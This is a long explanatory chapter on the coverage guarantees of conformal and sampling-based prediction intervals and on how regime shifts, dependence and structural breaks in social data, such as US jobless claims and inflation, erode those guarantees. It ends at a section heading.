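# Regime shifts in social data and the coverage guarantees of prediction intervals

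## Prediction intervals and what their coverage means

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster issues before an outcome is known and that should contain the outcome at a stated rate, called the nominal coverage and written 1 − α. With α = 0.1, nine outcomes in ten should fall inside the interval. Forecasters have traditionally set the width by assuming a shape for the distribution of their errors, usually a bell curve. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, point out that many economic and social series have more extreme values than a bell curve allows, so these intervals often understate the risk badly. Conformal prediction methods drop this assumption and set the width from the forecaster's past errors. Their standard coverage guarantee instead requires past and future observations to be exchangeable, meaning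 that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Inflation, unemployment, votes and epidemics often violate this condition because the process that generates the data changes.

Suppose a hypothetical agency forecasts how many people in the United States will file new claims for unemployment benefits each week, and must publish a range with each forecast. The US Labor Department's Office of Unemployment Insurance releases the count on Thursdays at 8:30 a.m. Each release covers the week that ended the previous Saturday, and the department generally revises the figure once, a week later (Larson and Sinclair 2020, *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19*). The agency makes its forecast right after one Thursday's release, for the release a week later. It must decide in advance whether the range is for the first published figure or the revised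 one, and here it is for the first. The offices that pay the benefits use the range to decide how many staff to schedule and how much cash to have ready. The forecasts and counts below are real.

### The split conformal recipe

The simplest conformal method is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in steps that come to this for the agency:

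1. Fit a forecaster on one part of the past data. Any forecaster will do, good or bad.
2. Hold back the rest. These n observations are the calibration data. The forecaster must not have learned from them, since its errors on data it has already seen would probably be too small.
3. For each held-back week, compute a score, which is a number measuring how far the outcome fell from its forecast. The usual choice is the absolute forecast error.
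4. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Call it q.
5. Publish the new forecast plus or minus q.

The n+1 in step 4 counts the coming week's unknown score along with the n past scores. This matters most when data are scarce. With only eight past scores, a 90% interval would need the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be unlimited to guarantee coverage. A finite interval needs at least nine scores, and with exactly nine, q is the largest.

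Wang and Girolimetto (2026) note in *conformalForecast*, a paper on software for such intervals, that the method works with any point forecast, including one that people made by judgement rather than with a statistical model. This is useful for benefit claims because forecasts are publicly available. MetaTrader's *United States Initial Jobless Claims*, a page in a trading platform's calendar of economic releases, lists a forecast and an outcome for every week from late January to early June 2026. The agency can use those forecasts instead of fitting a model, which leaves all the past weeks for calibration.

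For the 19 weeks ending 24 January to 30 May, the absolute errors in thousands of claims, sorted by size, were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9, 12, 13, 13, 18, 21, 23 and 24. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 23,000. The forecast for the week to 6 June was 226,000, so the agency published a range from 203,000 to 249,000. The actual count was 229,000, which is within the range.

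Suppose the agency then keeps using ±23,000. Its intervals are now static, meaning they are set from calibration data and not adjusted for later misses. Almost six months later, according to The Korea Times' *US weekly jobless claims fall to 57.5-year low* (2026), claims for the week to 28 November dropped to 181,000, the lowest count since May 1969. Economists had forecast 195,000, so the static interval runs from 172,000 to 218,000 and contains the count. A static interval can cover a record low as long as the forecast falls with it, because the interval's width depends on the size of the errors, not on the level of claims.

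However, the number 23 comes from only one week, the week to 7 February, when the forecast was 204,000 and the count was 227,000. The agency might have published a different range in June if that week had gone differently. How much this matters depends on what we mean by coverage.

### Three kinds of coverage

*Marginal coverage* is the probability that an interval contains its outcome, averaged over possible calibration errors and next outcomes. If a thousand agencies each had their own 19 errors and their own coming week, marginal coverage of 90% would mean that about 900 of their intervals contained the outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that split conformal prediction has marginal coverage of at least 1 − α whenever the data are exchangeable (their joint probability is the same in every order). This holds even for very small samples and very poor forecasters, though a poor forecaster's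 large errors make its intervals wide.

*Next-interval coverage* is the probability, given the past, that the next interval will contain its outcome. It applies to a single agency rather than the thousand imaginary ones, and it treats that agency's past errors and next interval as fixed, so only the coming week's outcome is uncertain. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, works with the complement of this probability, the true miss rate, and stresses that nobody ever observes it. On Thursday the agency learns whether its interval contained the outcome, but not whether the chance of that had been 90% or 60%.

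*Long-run average coverage* is the share of outcomes in a long sequence that fell inside their prediction intervals. Anyone with the published intervals and counts can calculate it.

If next-interval coverage were 90% at every date, marginal coverage would also be 90%, by averaging over possible pasts, and so would the long-run share, by the law of large numbers. But neither marginal nor long-run validity implies coverage at each forecast date or within every shorter stretch of time, as Wang and Girolimetto state for forecasting in general.

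An interval's long-run coverage can differ from its marginal coverage because of luck in the calibration data, even if the world never changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the coverage of an interval built from 19 of them follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution across calibration sets. Its average is 90%, as the marginal guarantee requires, but its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one set in twelve produces an interval that covers less than 80% of future outcomes. An agency that drew such a set and kept the same interval for years would see its long-run coverage settle below 80% too. The marginal guarantee would still hold, because it is an average over all calibration sets, including the unlucky ones. With 199 errors the standard deviation falls to about 2 points, but 199 weekly errors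 go back almost four years, and the labour market may have changed since the older ones were recorded.

Marginal and long-run coverage can also both be right while next-interval coverage is wrong in a way the agency could have noticed. Stocker and colleagues describe series, such as daily stock returns, in which turbulent days tend to cluster together, as do calm days. Suppose benefit claims behave like this, with one week in five turbulent, and a nominal 90% interval contains 97.5% of outcomes in calm weeks and 60% in turbulent ones. Its average coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. But an office in a turbulent spell has good reason to expect another turbulent week, when the interval has only a 60% chance of containing the outcome. The coverage gap (nominal minus attained coverage) is 30 percentage points for that office and zero on average.

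In a more drastic case, only the long-run share stays on target. Suppose a change in the benefit rules doubles the number of claims at the start of an agency's tenth year, and the agency keeps using its old forecaster. Its intervals were wide enough to contain every outcome in the first nine years, or 468 weeks, but they contain none in the tenth. The share over the whole decade is 468 out of 520, exactly 90%, even though marginal and next-interval coverage are both zero throughout the last year.

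Some methods directly target the long-run share of intervals that contain the outcome. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which widens the interval after each miss and narrows it after each success, brings this share to the nominal rate on any sequence of data, but some of the intervals it produces along the way may be unusable in practice. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that when every adjustment has the same size and the data are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the next interval contains the outcome swings indefinitely between values near 0% and values near 100%.

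Part of this conflict is unavoidable. Even if a forecaster knew the true probabilities and gave every interval exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the number of misses over T weeks would typically differ from αT, with α = 0.1, by about √(α(1−α)T), or 2.2 misses in a 52-week year. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) study methods that must keep the number of misses closer to the target than chance would. They require the permitted deviation of the long-run share of misses to shrink in proportion to T^−β, so a larger β means a stricter rule. Up to β = 1/2, a method can satisfy the rule on every sequence and still, on well-behaved data, accumulate errors in next-interval coverage no faster than √T, the rate of split conformal prediction. Beyond 1/2, these errors must grow like T^β, because the method has to depart repeatedly from the correct interval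 to keep the number of misses within the limit.

### Who needs which

The benefits office has to schedule staff for a particular week before it sees that week's outcome. If the range for that week is far too low, the office will have too few people to answer the phones, even if its intervals have a good record over the past decade. So it needs next-interval coverage, which it can never check directly.

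An auditor who reviews a finished period, by contrast, has the outcomes and can compute the share that fell inside the intervals, but must still allow for chance. If every interval in a year had exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome and the misses were independent, the agency would still miss eight or more weeks out of 52 in about one year out of seven. Coverage below 85% in a single year is therefore weak evidence of a bad method. Errors in a weekly economic series are seldom independent, and Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, work out how dependence over time changes the variation an auditor should expect. The length of the period also matters. Fang compares averages since the start of monitoring with averages over a recent window. One extra miss lowers a ten-year share of weekly outcomes by 0.2 percentage points and a four-week share by 25.

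Marginal coverage is most useful to someone choosing a procedure before seeing any data. If a ministry told 50 regional offices to apply the same 90% procedure, each to its own claims, it could expect about 45 of the 50 intervals to contain the actual value in a given week. This would be true even if the offices' errors were correlated, but a national shock could then make nearly all the intervals miss in the same week, and the ministry could not have foreseen that from the average alone.

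Something close to that happened in the spring of 2020. Larson and Sinclair report around 215,000 claims a week in February, followed within weeks by a count of more than 6 million, and every model in their comparison missed the initial shock. A coverage tally records such a week as one miss, the same as a week when the count falls a thousand claims outside the interval. An auditor with ten years of records would barely notice it, but it was the week that mattered most to the offices that had to pay the claims. The three kinds of coverage rest on different conditions, so a change in society can destroy one and leave another intact. The question is which kind survives such a change, and how much wider the intervals would have to be, or what assumptions a forecaster would have to add, to protect the others.

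## Why conformal and sampling-based bounds need exchangeable data

The marginal guarantee of split conformal prediction assumes that past and future data are exchangeable. Bounds from random samples, such as a poll's margin of error, depend on a similar assumption. The proofs are short enough to give here, and they show what goes wrong when the assumption fails. Often most of the proof still holds, but its conclusion then applies only to past data.

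### Exchangeable, independent, stationary

Observations are *independent and identically distributed* if they all have the same probability distribution and knowing some of them does not help to predict the others. They are *exchangeable* if reordering them does not change their joint probability. A series is *stationary* if shifting it in time does not change its joint probabilities, so any five consecutive weeks have the same joint distribution as any other five consecutive weeks. Independent and identically distributed data are always exchangeable, and exchangeable data are always stationary, but neither implication holds in reverse.

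Suppose an urn holds 100 ballots, 60 marked yes and 40 marked no, and someone draws ballots without putting them back. The probability of a yes followed by a no is 60/100 × 40/99, which equals the probability of a no followed by a yes, 40/100 × 60/99. Reordering a longer sequence also leaves its probability unchanged, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a yes on the first draw lowers the chance of a yes on the second from 60% to 59/99, or about 59.6%.

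A series can be stationary without being exchangeable. One example is an autoregression in which each week's value is 0.8 times the previous week's value plus a fresh random shock. Once it has settled down, it is stationary: neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.8 and weeks two apart have a correlation of 0.64, whatever the date. It is not exchangeable, because swapping the second and third weeks makes weeks one and three the first two values, and their correlation is 0.64 rather than 0.8.

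With a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.8, the series becomes a random walk. Each shock stays in the series forever, so the possible values spread out over time. After 100 weeks, their standard deviation is ten times what it was after one week. A random walk is neither stationary nor exchangeable because its values have different distributions on different dates.

| Data | Independent and identically distributed | Exchangeable | Stationary |
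|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of one known coin | yes | yes | yes |
| Ballots from an urn, without replacement | no | yes | yes, until the urn is empty |
| Autoregression with coefficient 0.8 | no | no | yes |
| Random walk | no | no | no |

Conformal prediction requires the scores to be exchangeable, but not the outcomes. The natural forecast for a random walk is its latest value, and the errors of that forecast are the shocks, which are independent and identically distributed, so the conformal guarantee can hold exactly. Zhai and colleagues give a similar example, in which the outcome contains a very persistent component but the forecaster observes and removes it, leaving independent errors.

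Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, point out that scores can depend on each other even when the outcomes are exchangeable, if the forecaster uses recent outcomes as inputs. Suppose the outcomes are independent draws and the forecaster predicts that each outcome will equal the previous one. Each outcome then enters two consecutive errors, first as the outcome and then as the forecast.

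### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose an economy is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy. A fragile economy has a 2% chance of a financial crisis each month and a sturdy one has a 0.2% chance, and within each type the months are independent. To someone who doesn't know the type, the months are exchangeable but not independent. The chance of a crisis in January is 1.1%. If one occurs then, the economy is probably fragile, and the chance for February rises to about 1.8%.

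The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes has this structure. There is some unknown rate p, and given p the outcomes are independent with that rate. In symbols, the probability of any particular sequence with k crises in n months is

∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p),

where μ describes the uncertainty about p. In the example, μ puts half its weight on 2% and half on 0.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that later authors extended the theorem from yes-or-no outcomes to almost any kind of data.

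The sequence has to be infinite, or at least long. Ballots drawn from the urn are exchangeable, but each yes makes the next yes less likely, whereas uncertainty about a common rate can only make it more likely. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman later proved an approximate version for finite sequences. Observed draws that are a small part of a much longer exchangeable sequence behave almost like draws with an unknown common rate.

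De Finetti regarded probability as a person's degree of belief, so he saw exchangeability as that person's judgement, not a physical property of the data. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, accordingly presents the representation theorem as a result about exchangeable beliefs. In a 1974 preface, quoted in English in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)*, de Finetti argues that the frequency view of probability requires single events to be equally probable and independent, but can hardly define either notion for a single event. He thought a judgement of exchangeability gave the results that frequentists wanted.

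A forecaster who treats 300 months of crisis records as exchangeable must give the same probability to a record with five crises in the first year and none since as to one with five crises in the last year and none before. She must also draw the same conclusion about next month from both records. I suspect few people would do that for a real economy.

She can check part of the judgement against data. In a permutation test, she computes a statistic, say the difference in average error between the first and second halves of the record, and compares it with the values from many random shuffles of the record. If the real order gives a more extreme value than nearly all the shuffled ones, that is evidence against exchangeability. But the test can only use past months, so a record of 300 months that passes it may still be a poor guide to month 301.

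### The rank argument

The proof of the conformal guarantee is mostly counting. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the past scores and Sₙ₊₁ the still unknown score of the next outcome. Let k be (n+1)(1−α) rounded up to a whole number, and let q be the k-th smallest past score. Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal and that k is at most n. The interval contains the outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

1. Put the coming score into the list with the past ones and let R be its rank among all n+1 scores, counting from the smallest.
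2. The interval contains the outcome exactly when R ≤ k. If R ≤ k, at most k − 1 past scores are smaller than the coming one, so the k-th smallest past score must be larger than it. If R > k, at least k past scores are smaller than the coming one, so q is too small.
3. R is equally likely to be any of the numbers 1 to n+1. **This is the line that uses exchangeability.** Given the n+1 values but not their order, every order has the same probability, so each value has a chance of 1/(n+1) of being the last.
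4. The probability that R ≤ k is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α.

For the agency with 19 past errors, k is 18 and the probability is 18/20, or 90%. Equal scores can raise coverage but not lower it.

Steps 1 and 2 hold for any list of numbers, including errors from a pandemic, and step 4 is arithmetic. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, the quality of the forecasts or the independence of the scores. The probability in the guarantee comes entirely from step 3. If forecast errors grew every week, the next error would always have rank n+1, and the interval would never contain the outcome, however long the record.

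Step 3 also requires less than full exchangeability. The guarantee concerns only the rank of the last score, so a predictable order among the earlier scores doesn't weaken it. The guarantee depends on whether the coming week is more likely than a typical past week to have one of the largest errors.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the agency trains its own forecaster, the calibration scores and the coming score have to be exchangeable given the training data. This condition holds if the whole dataset is exchangeable. In a time series, however, the first calibration weeks come right after the training weeks and may resemble them more than the coming week does, so the forecaster's errors in those first weeks could be unusually small.

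### Bounds from random samples

A second family of bounds starts from how often something happened in a sample. Suppose an agency draws 1,000 benefit claims at random from a large archive and finds that 12% contain a mistake. How far could this be from the rate p in the whole archive? Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample share misses p by ε or more to at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is the sample size. To get a 95% margin, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for ε:

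ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2000) ≈ 0.043.

So the margin is about ±4.3 percentage points, and the rate in the archive should be between 7.7% and 16.3%.

The proof sets Xᵢ = 1 if the i-th claim contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. By Markov's inequality, which holds for any data, the probability that the sum of the Xᵢ − p reaches nε is at most e^(−λnε) times the expected value of e^(λΣ(Xᵢ−p)), for any positive number λ. The next step uses independence to split that expected value into a product of n expected values, one for each claim. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) because each Xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Choosing λ = 4ε gives e^(−2nε²), and the factor 2 allows for errors in both directions.

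If the draws are exchangeable but not independent, the argument still works for long sequences. By de Finetti's theorem, the draws are independent given the unknown rate p, so the sample share is probably close to p. The bound also holds for draws without replacement.

The proof holds even when observations have different rates. The inequality then limits the distance between the sample share and the average rate of the n observations in the sample. To draw a conclusion about the next observation from this, a forecaster must also assume that its rate equals that average, which the proof does not show.

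The gap is clearest when the event has never happened. Suppose a country has gone 300 months, or 25 years, without a banking crisis. If each month independently has the same crisis probability p, the chance of seeing no crises is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is at least 5% only if p is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1% a month. A common approximation for this bound is three divided by the number of trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser upper bound of about 8%, because it has to hold for common events as well as rare ones.

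Even taken at face value, this bound means that twenty-five years without a crisis can't rule out a rate of 0.99% a month. At that rate, the chance of a crisis is 11% within a year and 70% within ten years.

The expression (1 − p)³⁰⁰ uses both assumptions. We can multiply the monthly probabilities because we assume the months are independent, and we can use the same p throughout because we assume every month has the same crisis probability. To apply the bound to month 301, we have to assume that it has the same p too. Suppose the government abolishes limits on bank borrowing at the end of month 300, and the crisis probability rises to 5% a month. The record is still accurate and the calculation still correctly bounds the old rate, but the bound does not apply to the new rate.

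If we assume only that the 301 months are exchangeable, we can use the rank argument again. A lone crisis is equally likely to fall in any of the months, so the probability that month 301 has the only crisis is at most 1/301, or 0.33%. Likewise, the forecast error in month 301 has at most a 1/301 chance of exceeding all 300 earlier errors. These are marginal probabilities, so they don't give the chance of a crisis in month 301 once we know that the first 300 were quiet.

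That chance depends on what the forecaster believed at the start. Pólya's urn, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use as an example of exchangeable data, illustrates this if the starting marbles represent the forecaster's initial belief. The urn starts with one crisis marble and one calm marble, and each marble drawn is put back with another of the same colour. After 300 calm draws the urn contains 301 calm marbles and one crisis marble, so the next draw is a crisis with probability 1/302, or 0.33%. If the urn had started with ten crisis marbles and one calm one, the probability would be 10/311, or 3.2%. The draws are exchangeable in both cases and the record is the same, but the probabilities differ by a factor of almost ten.

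### What a poll's margin of error covers

A pollster draws 1,000 names at random from a register of several million voters, and all of them answer. For a sample this size, pollsters usually report a 95% margin of about ±3.1 points, instead of the ±4.3 from Hoeffding's inequality. They get the smaller figure by approximating the distribution of the sample share with a bell curve, whose standard deviation is at most √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 points. 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre.

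The pollster creates exchangeability here by drawing the names at random, like the ballots from the urn, so it requires no assumption about voters. The draws are exchangeable however voters differ, even if they live in like-minded neighbourhoods and copy their friends' opinions. An unsampled voter on the register corresponds to month 301, and the random draw ensures that she is no different on average from the voters in the sample.

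The margin therefore applies to the answers that everyone on the register would have given on the day of the poll. It does not account for voters who refuse to answer or who change their minds before the election, which is partly why polls can miss a result by more than their stated margin.

Monthly inflation and unemployment figures arrive in time order rather than by random draw, so the month being forecast always comes last. Whether it resembles earlier months depends on the economy. Exchangeability can therefore only be assumed for a time series, and for most series the assumption is clearly false.

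### Why the method often works on time series anyway

Conformal intervals don't always fail on time series, even when the data aren't exchangeable. In *Calibrated Quantile Prediction for Growth-at-Risk*, Bogani, Fontana and colleagues (2024) used a conformal method to estimate how bad US economic growth might get. They acknowledge that time series violate exchangeability and that their guarantee then no longer holds. The conformal adjustment still brought their estimates closer to the stated probabilities, both one quarter and one year ahead.

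Many series are stationary, or close to it, and the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart. Last week's error may help to predict this week's, but the error from two years ago hardly does. The coefficient β(τ) measures how much dependence remains across a gap of τ observations. It is the total variation distance between the distribution of the actual series, with the gap cut out, and the distribution it would have if the parts before and after the gap were independent. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If β(τ) is close to zero, knowing what happened before the gap barely helps to predict what comes after it.

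Barber and Pananjady prove that split conformal prediction on a stationary series loses at most

τ/(n+1) + 2β(τ)

of its marginal coverage, for whichever gap τ makes this sum smallest. This version of the bound is for a forecaster trained on separate data and for scores that each depend on a single observation. The proof repairs step 3 of the rank argument. In an exchangeable series, any past score could trade places with the coming one. In a dependent series a direct swap would tear a score away from its neighbours, so they cut the series in two, delete τ observations at the cut and switch the order of the two pieces. If the pieces are nearly independent, the switch barely changes the joint distribution, and it costs at most 2β(τ). Deleting τ scores can shift the ranks by no more than τ places out of n+1, which is the first term.

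Suppose the agency's forecast errors are stationary and each one combines the shocks of the current week and the previous four. Errors more than four weeks apart are then independent, so β(4) = 0 and the loss is at most 4/(n+1). With 199 past errors, that is 2 percentage points, so coverage is at least 88%. With 19 errors, the loss could be as high as 20 points. In a simulation of errors built this way, Barber and Pananjady found that the loss appeared to be proportional to the number of weeks that shocks lingered and inversely proportional to the length of the record.

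When dependence never reaches zero, the guarantee takes longer to become useful. If β(τ) starts at 1 and shrinks by a fifth with every extra week, the bound for 199 errors allows a coverage loss of 12 points. Reducing that loss to below 2 points takes a little over 1,700 weekly errors, or about 33 years of data. Few labour markets stay the same for that long, so the record may well contain a change that harms coverage more than the dependence does.

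This is a worst-case bound, and intervals for a typical series should lose less coverage. But the bound can't be improved much for stationary series in general. Barber and Pananjady construct series for which 90% intervals lose at least 22.5% of the coverage that the bound allows them to lose. They also show that dependence can't make the intervals contain the outcome much more often than intended.

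In simulations, coverage has fallen only slightly unless the dependence was extreme. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, had earlier proved a weaker bound, whose first term is roughly the square root of τ/n, and tested the method on autoregressions like the one above. With a nominal coverage of 90%, coverage stayed above 89% for coefficients up to 0.99, but fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. A shock loses half its effect after 69 periods at a coefficient of 0.99. At 0.999 this takes 693 periods, or more than 13 years of weekly data, and the series is hard to distinguish from a random walk.

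They also tried the method on minute-by-minute returns for the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 share index in 2021. Coverage over the year was slightly below 90% for all three. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. They used returns because prices are far from stationary, and they recalibrated every minute on the latest 500 errors. An agency with a monthly series would need almost 42 years to collect 500 errors.

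Dependence as measured by β doesn't strictly have to fade either. Zhai and colleagues instead measure how much changing one past shock would alter later scores. They simulate a series in which each value exactly determines all the earlier ones, so β never fades, and still get 90.2% coverage with 4,096 calibration scores, compared with 88.8% with 32.

### Long memory and the scatter of realised coverage

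Dependence affects the share of covered outcomes that an auditor finds in one particular period much more than it affects marginal coverage. If scores are independent, the share has a standard error of about √(α(1−α)(1/n + 1/m)), where n is the number of calibration scores and m is the number of outcomes in the audit. For 199 calibration weeks and a one-year audit, this is 4.7 percentage points.

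Zhai and colleagues simulated two standard models of series in which turbulent periods cluster. The standard deviation of realised coverage was 1.4 times the formula's value in the first model and almost twice the formula's value in the second. An auditor who used the formula to set a 5% false alarm rate would have had a rate of 16% in the first model and 32% in the second. If benefit claims behaved like the second model, a year with only 81% coverage would be about one standard deviation below target, which would not be a reason to discard the method.

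The scatter is far worse in series with long memory, where correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. In the most persistent case that Zhai and colleagues report in detail, they used about a million calibration scores and audited about a million further outcomes. The middle 95% of realised coverage rates still ran from 84.3% to 94.0%. With independent scores, the range would have been roughly 89.9% to 90.1%. Halving the scatter in this case takes 32 times as many observations, compared with four times for independent data.

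The same researchers found that about 91.2% of outcomes for hourly electricity demand in New England fell inside nominal 90% intervals. A test that assumed exchangeable scores rejected the 90% claim, while their own test, which allows for long memory, did not. Long memory also makes a good record over several years weaker evidence than it appears, because a persistent series may still be in a favourable stretch.

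### When the process itself changes

All of these results assume that the series is stationary. Oliveira and colleagues also sketch a bound for series that are not, which includes an additional loss of coverage. This loss equals the total variation distance between the distribution of the new observation and that of a calibration observation picked at random. It can be as large as 1, and more calibration data from the old process does not reduce it, although such data does reduce the loss from dependence.

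Dependence that fades usually lowers marginal coverage by a few points in a long record, whereas a change in the process can eliminate it. Suppose the agency's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000 claims, and it has enough data that its 90% interval is almost exactly ±16,450. Then the process changes, and the forecasts are 40,000 claims too low on average, with the same scatter as before. The interval now contains fewer than 1% of the counts. Calibrating on another 20,000 errors from before the change would not help, because the interval would still be ±16,450.

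## Structural breaks, trends and crises in social data

In the example where the forecasts ended up 40,000 claims too low, only the average error changed. Social data can change in several other ways, and the damage to a prediction interval depends on the kind of change. A *structural break* is a date at which the process that generates a series changes, and a *regime* is a stretch of time between breaks in which the process stays the same. *Forecasting with Breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) uses a narrower definition, in which a break is a permanent change in a model's parameters. That excludes wars, epidemics and recessions that eventually end, although they can make an interval just as unreliable while they last.

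### Kinds of change

After a *shift in level*, outcomes stay above or below the forecasts by a roughly constant amount. Forecasts of US inflation had this problem for decades. Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares inflation with forecasts made two quarters ahead by the Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were too low between 1970 and 1980, a period of repeated oil price shocks, and then too high for two decades. The errors roughly cancelled over the whole period, so a standard test did not detect bias. Rossi then repeated the test on shorter windows and found bias in both sets.

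A *shift in spread* changes how widely the errors scatter without changing their average. Several US economic series became much steadier in the mid-1980s, at the start of what economists call the Great Moderation, which lasted until the financial crisis of 2007. Intervals calibrated before the Great Moderation would probably have been too wide during it, and intervals calibrated during it would probably have been too narrow for the crisis.

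The *relation between predictors and outcome* can also change, so that the same predictor values lead to different outcomes. The Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment, is a well-known example. Rossi cites evidence that its coefficients vary over time, so 5% unemployment may predict one inflation rate in one decade and a different rate in the next.

A *trend* is a gradual movement in one direction. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, give the example of the average age at death in rich countries, which has risen by nearly three years per decade since around 1860. Forecasts based on a long-run average would have fallen further behind each year, while adding the usual gain to the latest figure would have worked well in most years. The main exception was the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed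 it.

That interruption was a *short crisis*, a disruption after which a series returns to roughly its old behaviour. US unemployment claims went through a much larger one in 2020. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) reported 282,000 new claims in the week to 14 March and 3,283,000 in the week to 21 March. The previous record was 695,000, from October 1982. Over the 52 weeks to 7 March, weekly claims had averaged 216,000 with a standard deviation of about 7,000, so 3,283,000 was almost 440 standard deviations above the average. A week later the department reported 6,648,000 claims.

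The crisis was short by the standards of economic history, but an office that schedules staff a week ahead would have experienced it as a new regime. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2021) reports 719,000 claims in the week to 27 March 2021, still more than three times the old average. By June 2026 the count was back to 229,000.

The same releases contain an example of *covariate shift*, in which the mix of predictor values changes but the outcome's dependence on them stays the same. Suppose the agency also predicts each new claimant's benefit from the claimant's state, because each state has its own benefit rules. Between the two weeks in March, California's share of all new claims fell from 23% to 6% and Pennsylvania's rose from 6% to 13%. If the distribution of benefits within each state stayed the same, this was a pure covariate shift.

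States attributed the layoffs mainly to service industries, especially hotels and restaurants, whose workers may receive smaller benefits than the usual claimant. If so, an agency that knew only the claimant's state would see a change in the relation between state and benefit. If it also used the claimant's industry as a predictor, the same event might instead be a covariate shift. The classification therefore depends partly on what the forecaster measures.

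Finally, some regimes *recur*. The US economy alternates between expansions and recessions, as dated by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, calculates that output grew at an average annual rate of 4.5% in the quarters the committee classed as expansions. Of those quarters, 95% were followed by another quarter of expansion, which implies that expansions last about 20 quarters, or five years, on average.

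These categories are easier to apply to past data than when forecasting. UK inflation rose rapidly from mid-2021 and peaked at over 9% in late 2022, after supply disruptions, the end of the pandemic lockdowns and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, treat this as a series of breaks in the trend of the price level. A break in that trend appears as a shift in the level of the inflation rate and as a brief spike in the change of the inflation rate.

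They also point out that a single large error could come from a one-off outlier, a shift in level or a new trend. Suppose a monthly forecast that has been reliable for years turns out three standard deviations too low. If the cause was an outlier, the old forecast should be right again next month. If it was a shift in level, the next outcome should again be about three standard deviations above the forecast, and if it was the first month of a steady new trend, about six. The old 90% interval would contain the next outcome with a probability of 90% after an outlier, 9% after a shift in level and almost zero after the start of a trend. The forecaster has to guess the cause from only one observation.

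### What the changes do to a 90% interval

Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and measure everything in standard deviations of those errors. The 90% interval is then the forecast ±1.645. If the outcomes move up by δ and their spread is multiplied by k, the old interval's coverage becomes

Φ((1.645 − δ)/k) − Φ((−1.645 − δ)/k),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x.

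| Change | Coverage | Outcomes above the interval | Outcomes below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Level up by 1 standard deviation | 74% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Level up by 2 standard deviations | 36% | 64% | under 0.1% |
| Level up by 3 standard deviations | 9% | 91% | under 0.1% |
| Spread doubled | 59% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Spread halved | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A level shift of two standard deviations reduces coverage more than a doubling of the spread, although restoring 90% coverage takes an interval of about ±3.3 original standard deviations in either case. After an upward level shift, nearly all misses fall above the interval, so a benefits office would repeatedly be short of staff. After a doubling of the spread, it would have too many staff about as often as too few.

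Trends cause the same losses of coverage, but later. If outcomes drift up by 0.05 standard deviations a month and the forecasts ignore the drift, the loss is far too small to notice in the first few months, but coverage falls to 74% after 20 months, 36% after 40 and 9% after 60. An auditor who averaged coverage over the first 40 months would expect about 69%, almost twice the coverage of the latest interval.

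Under covariate shift, how much coverage is lost depends on how much coverage already differed between groups. Suppose the prediction intervals contain 95% of outcomes in one group and 70% in another, and the first group makes up four fifths of the cases. Overall coverage is 90%. If the first group's share falls to two fifths, overall coverage falls to 80%, even though nothing has changed within either group. If the intervals had covered 90% of outcomes in each group, overall coverage would have stayed at 90%.

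Rossi gives a related example in which the outcome equals a fixed multiple of a predictor plus noise, but the forecaster leaves the predictor out, so its movements become part of the forecast errors. Suppose these movements initially have the same standard deviation as the noise. If the predictor's standard deviation then doubles, coverage drops from 90% to about 70%, although the relation between predictor and outcome has not changed. A forecaster who had used the predictor correctly would still have 90% coverage.

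Real forecast errors have more extreme values than a bell curve, so these percentages are only a guide. Shifts are measured in standard deviations of the forecast errors, not of the series itself, so a given shift reduces coverage more when the forecasts used to be more accurate. A lasting error of 10,000 in claims forecasts greatly reduces coverage if the forecasts usually missed by around 5,000, but only slightly if they usually missed by 20,000.

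### Why level shifts cause most forecast failures

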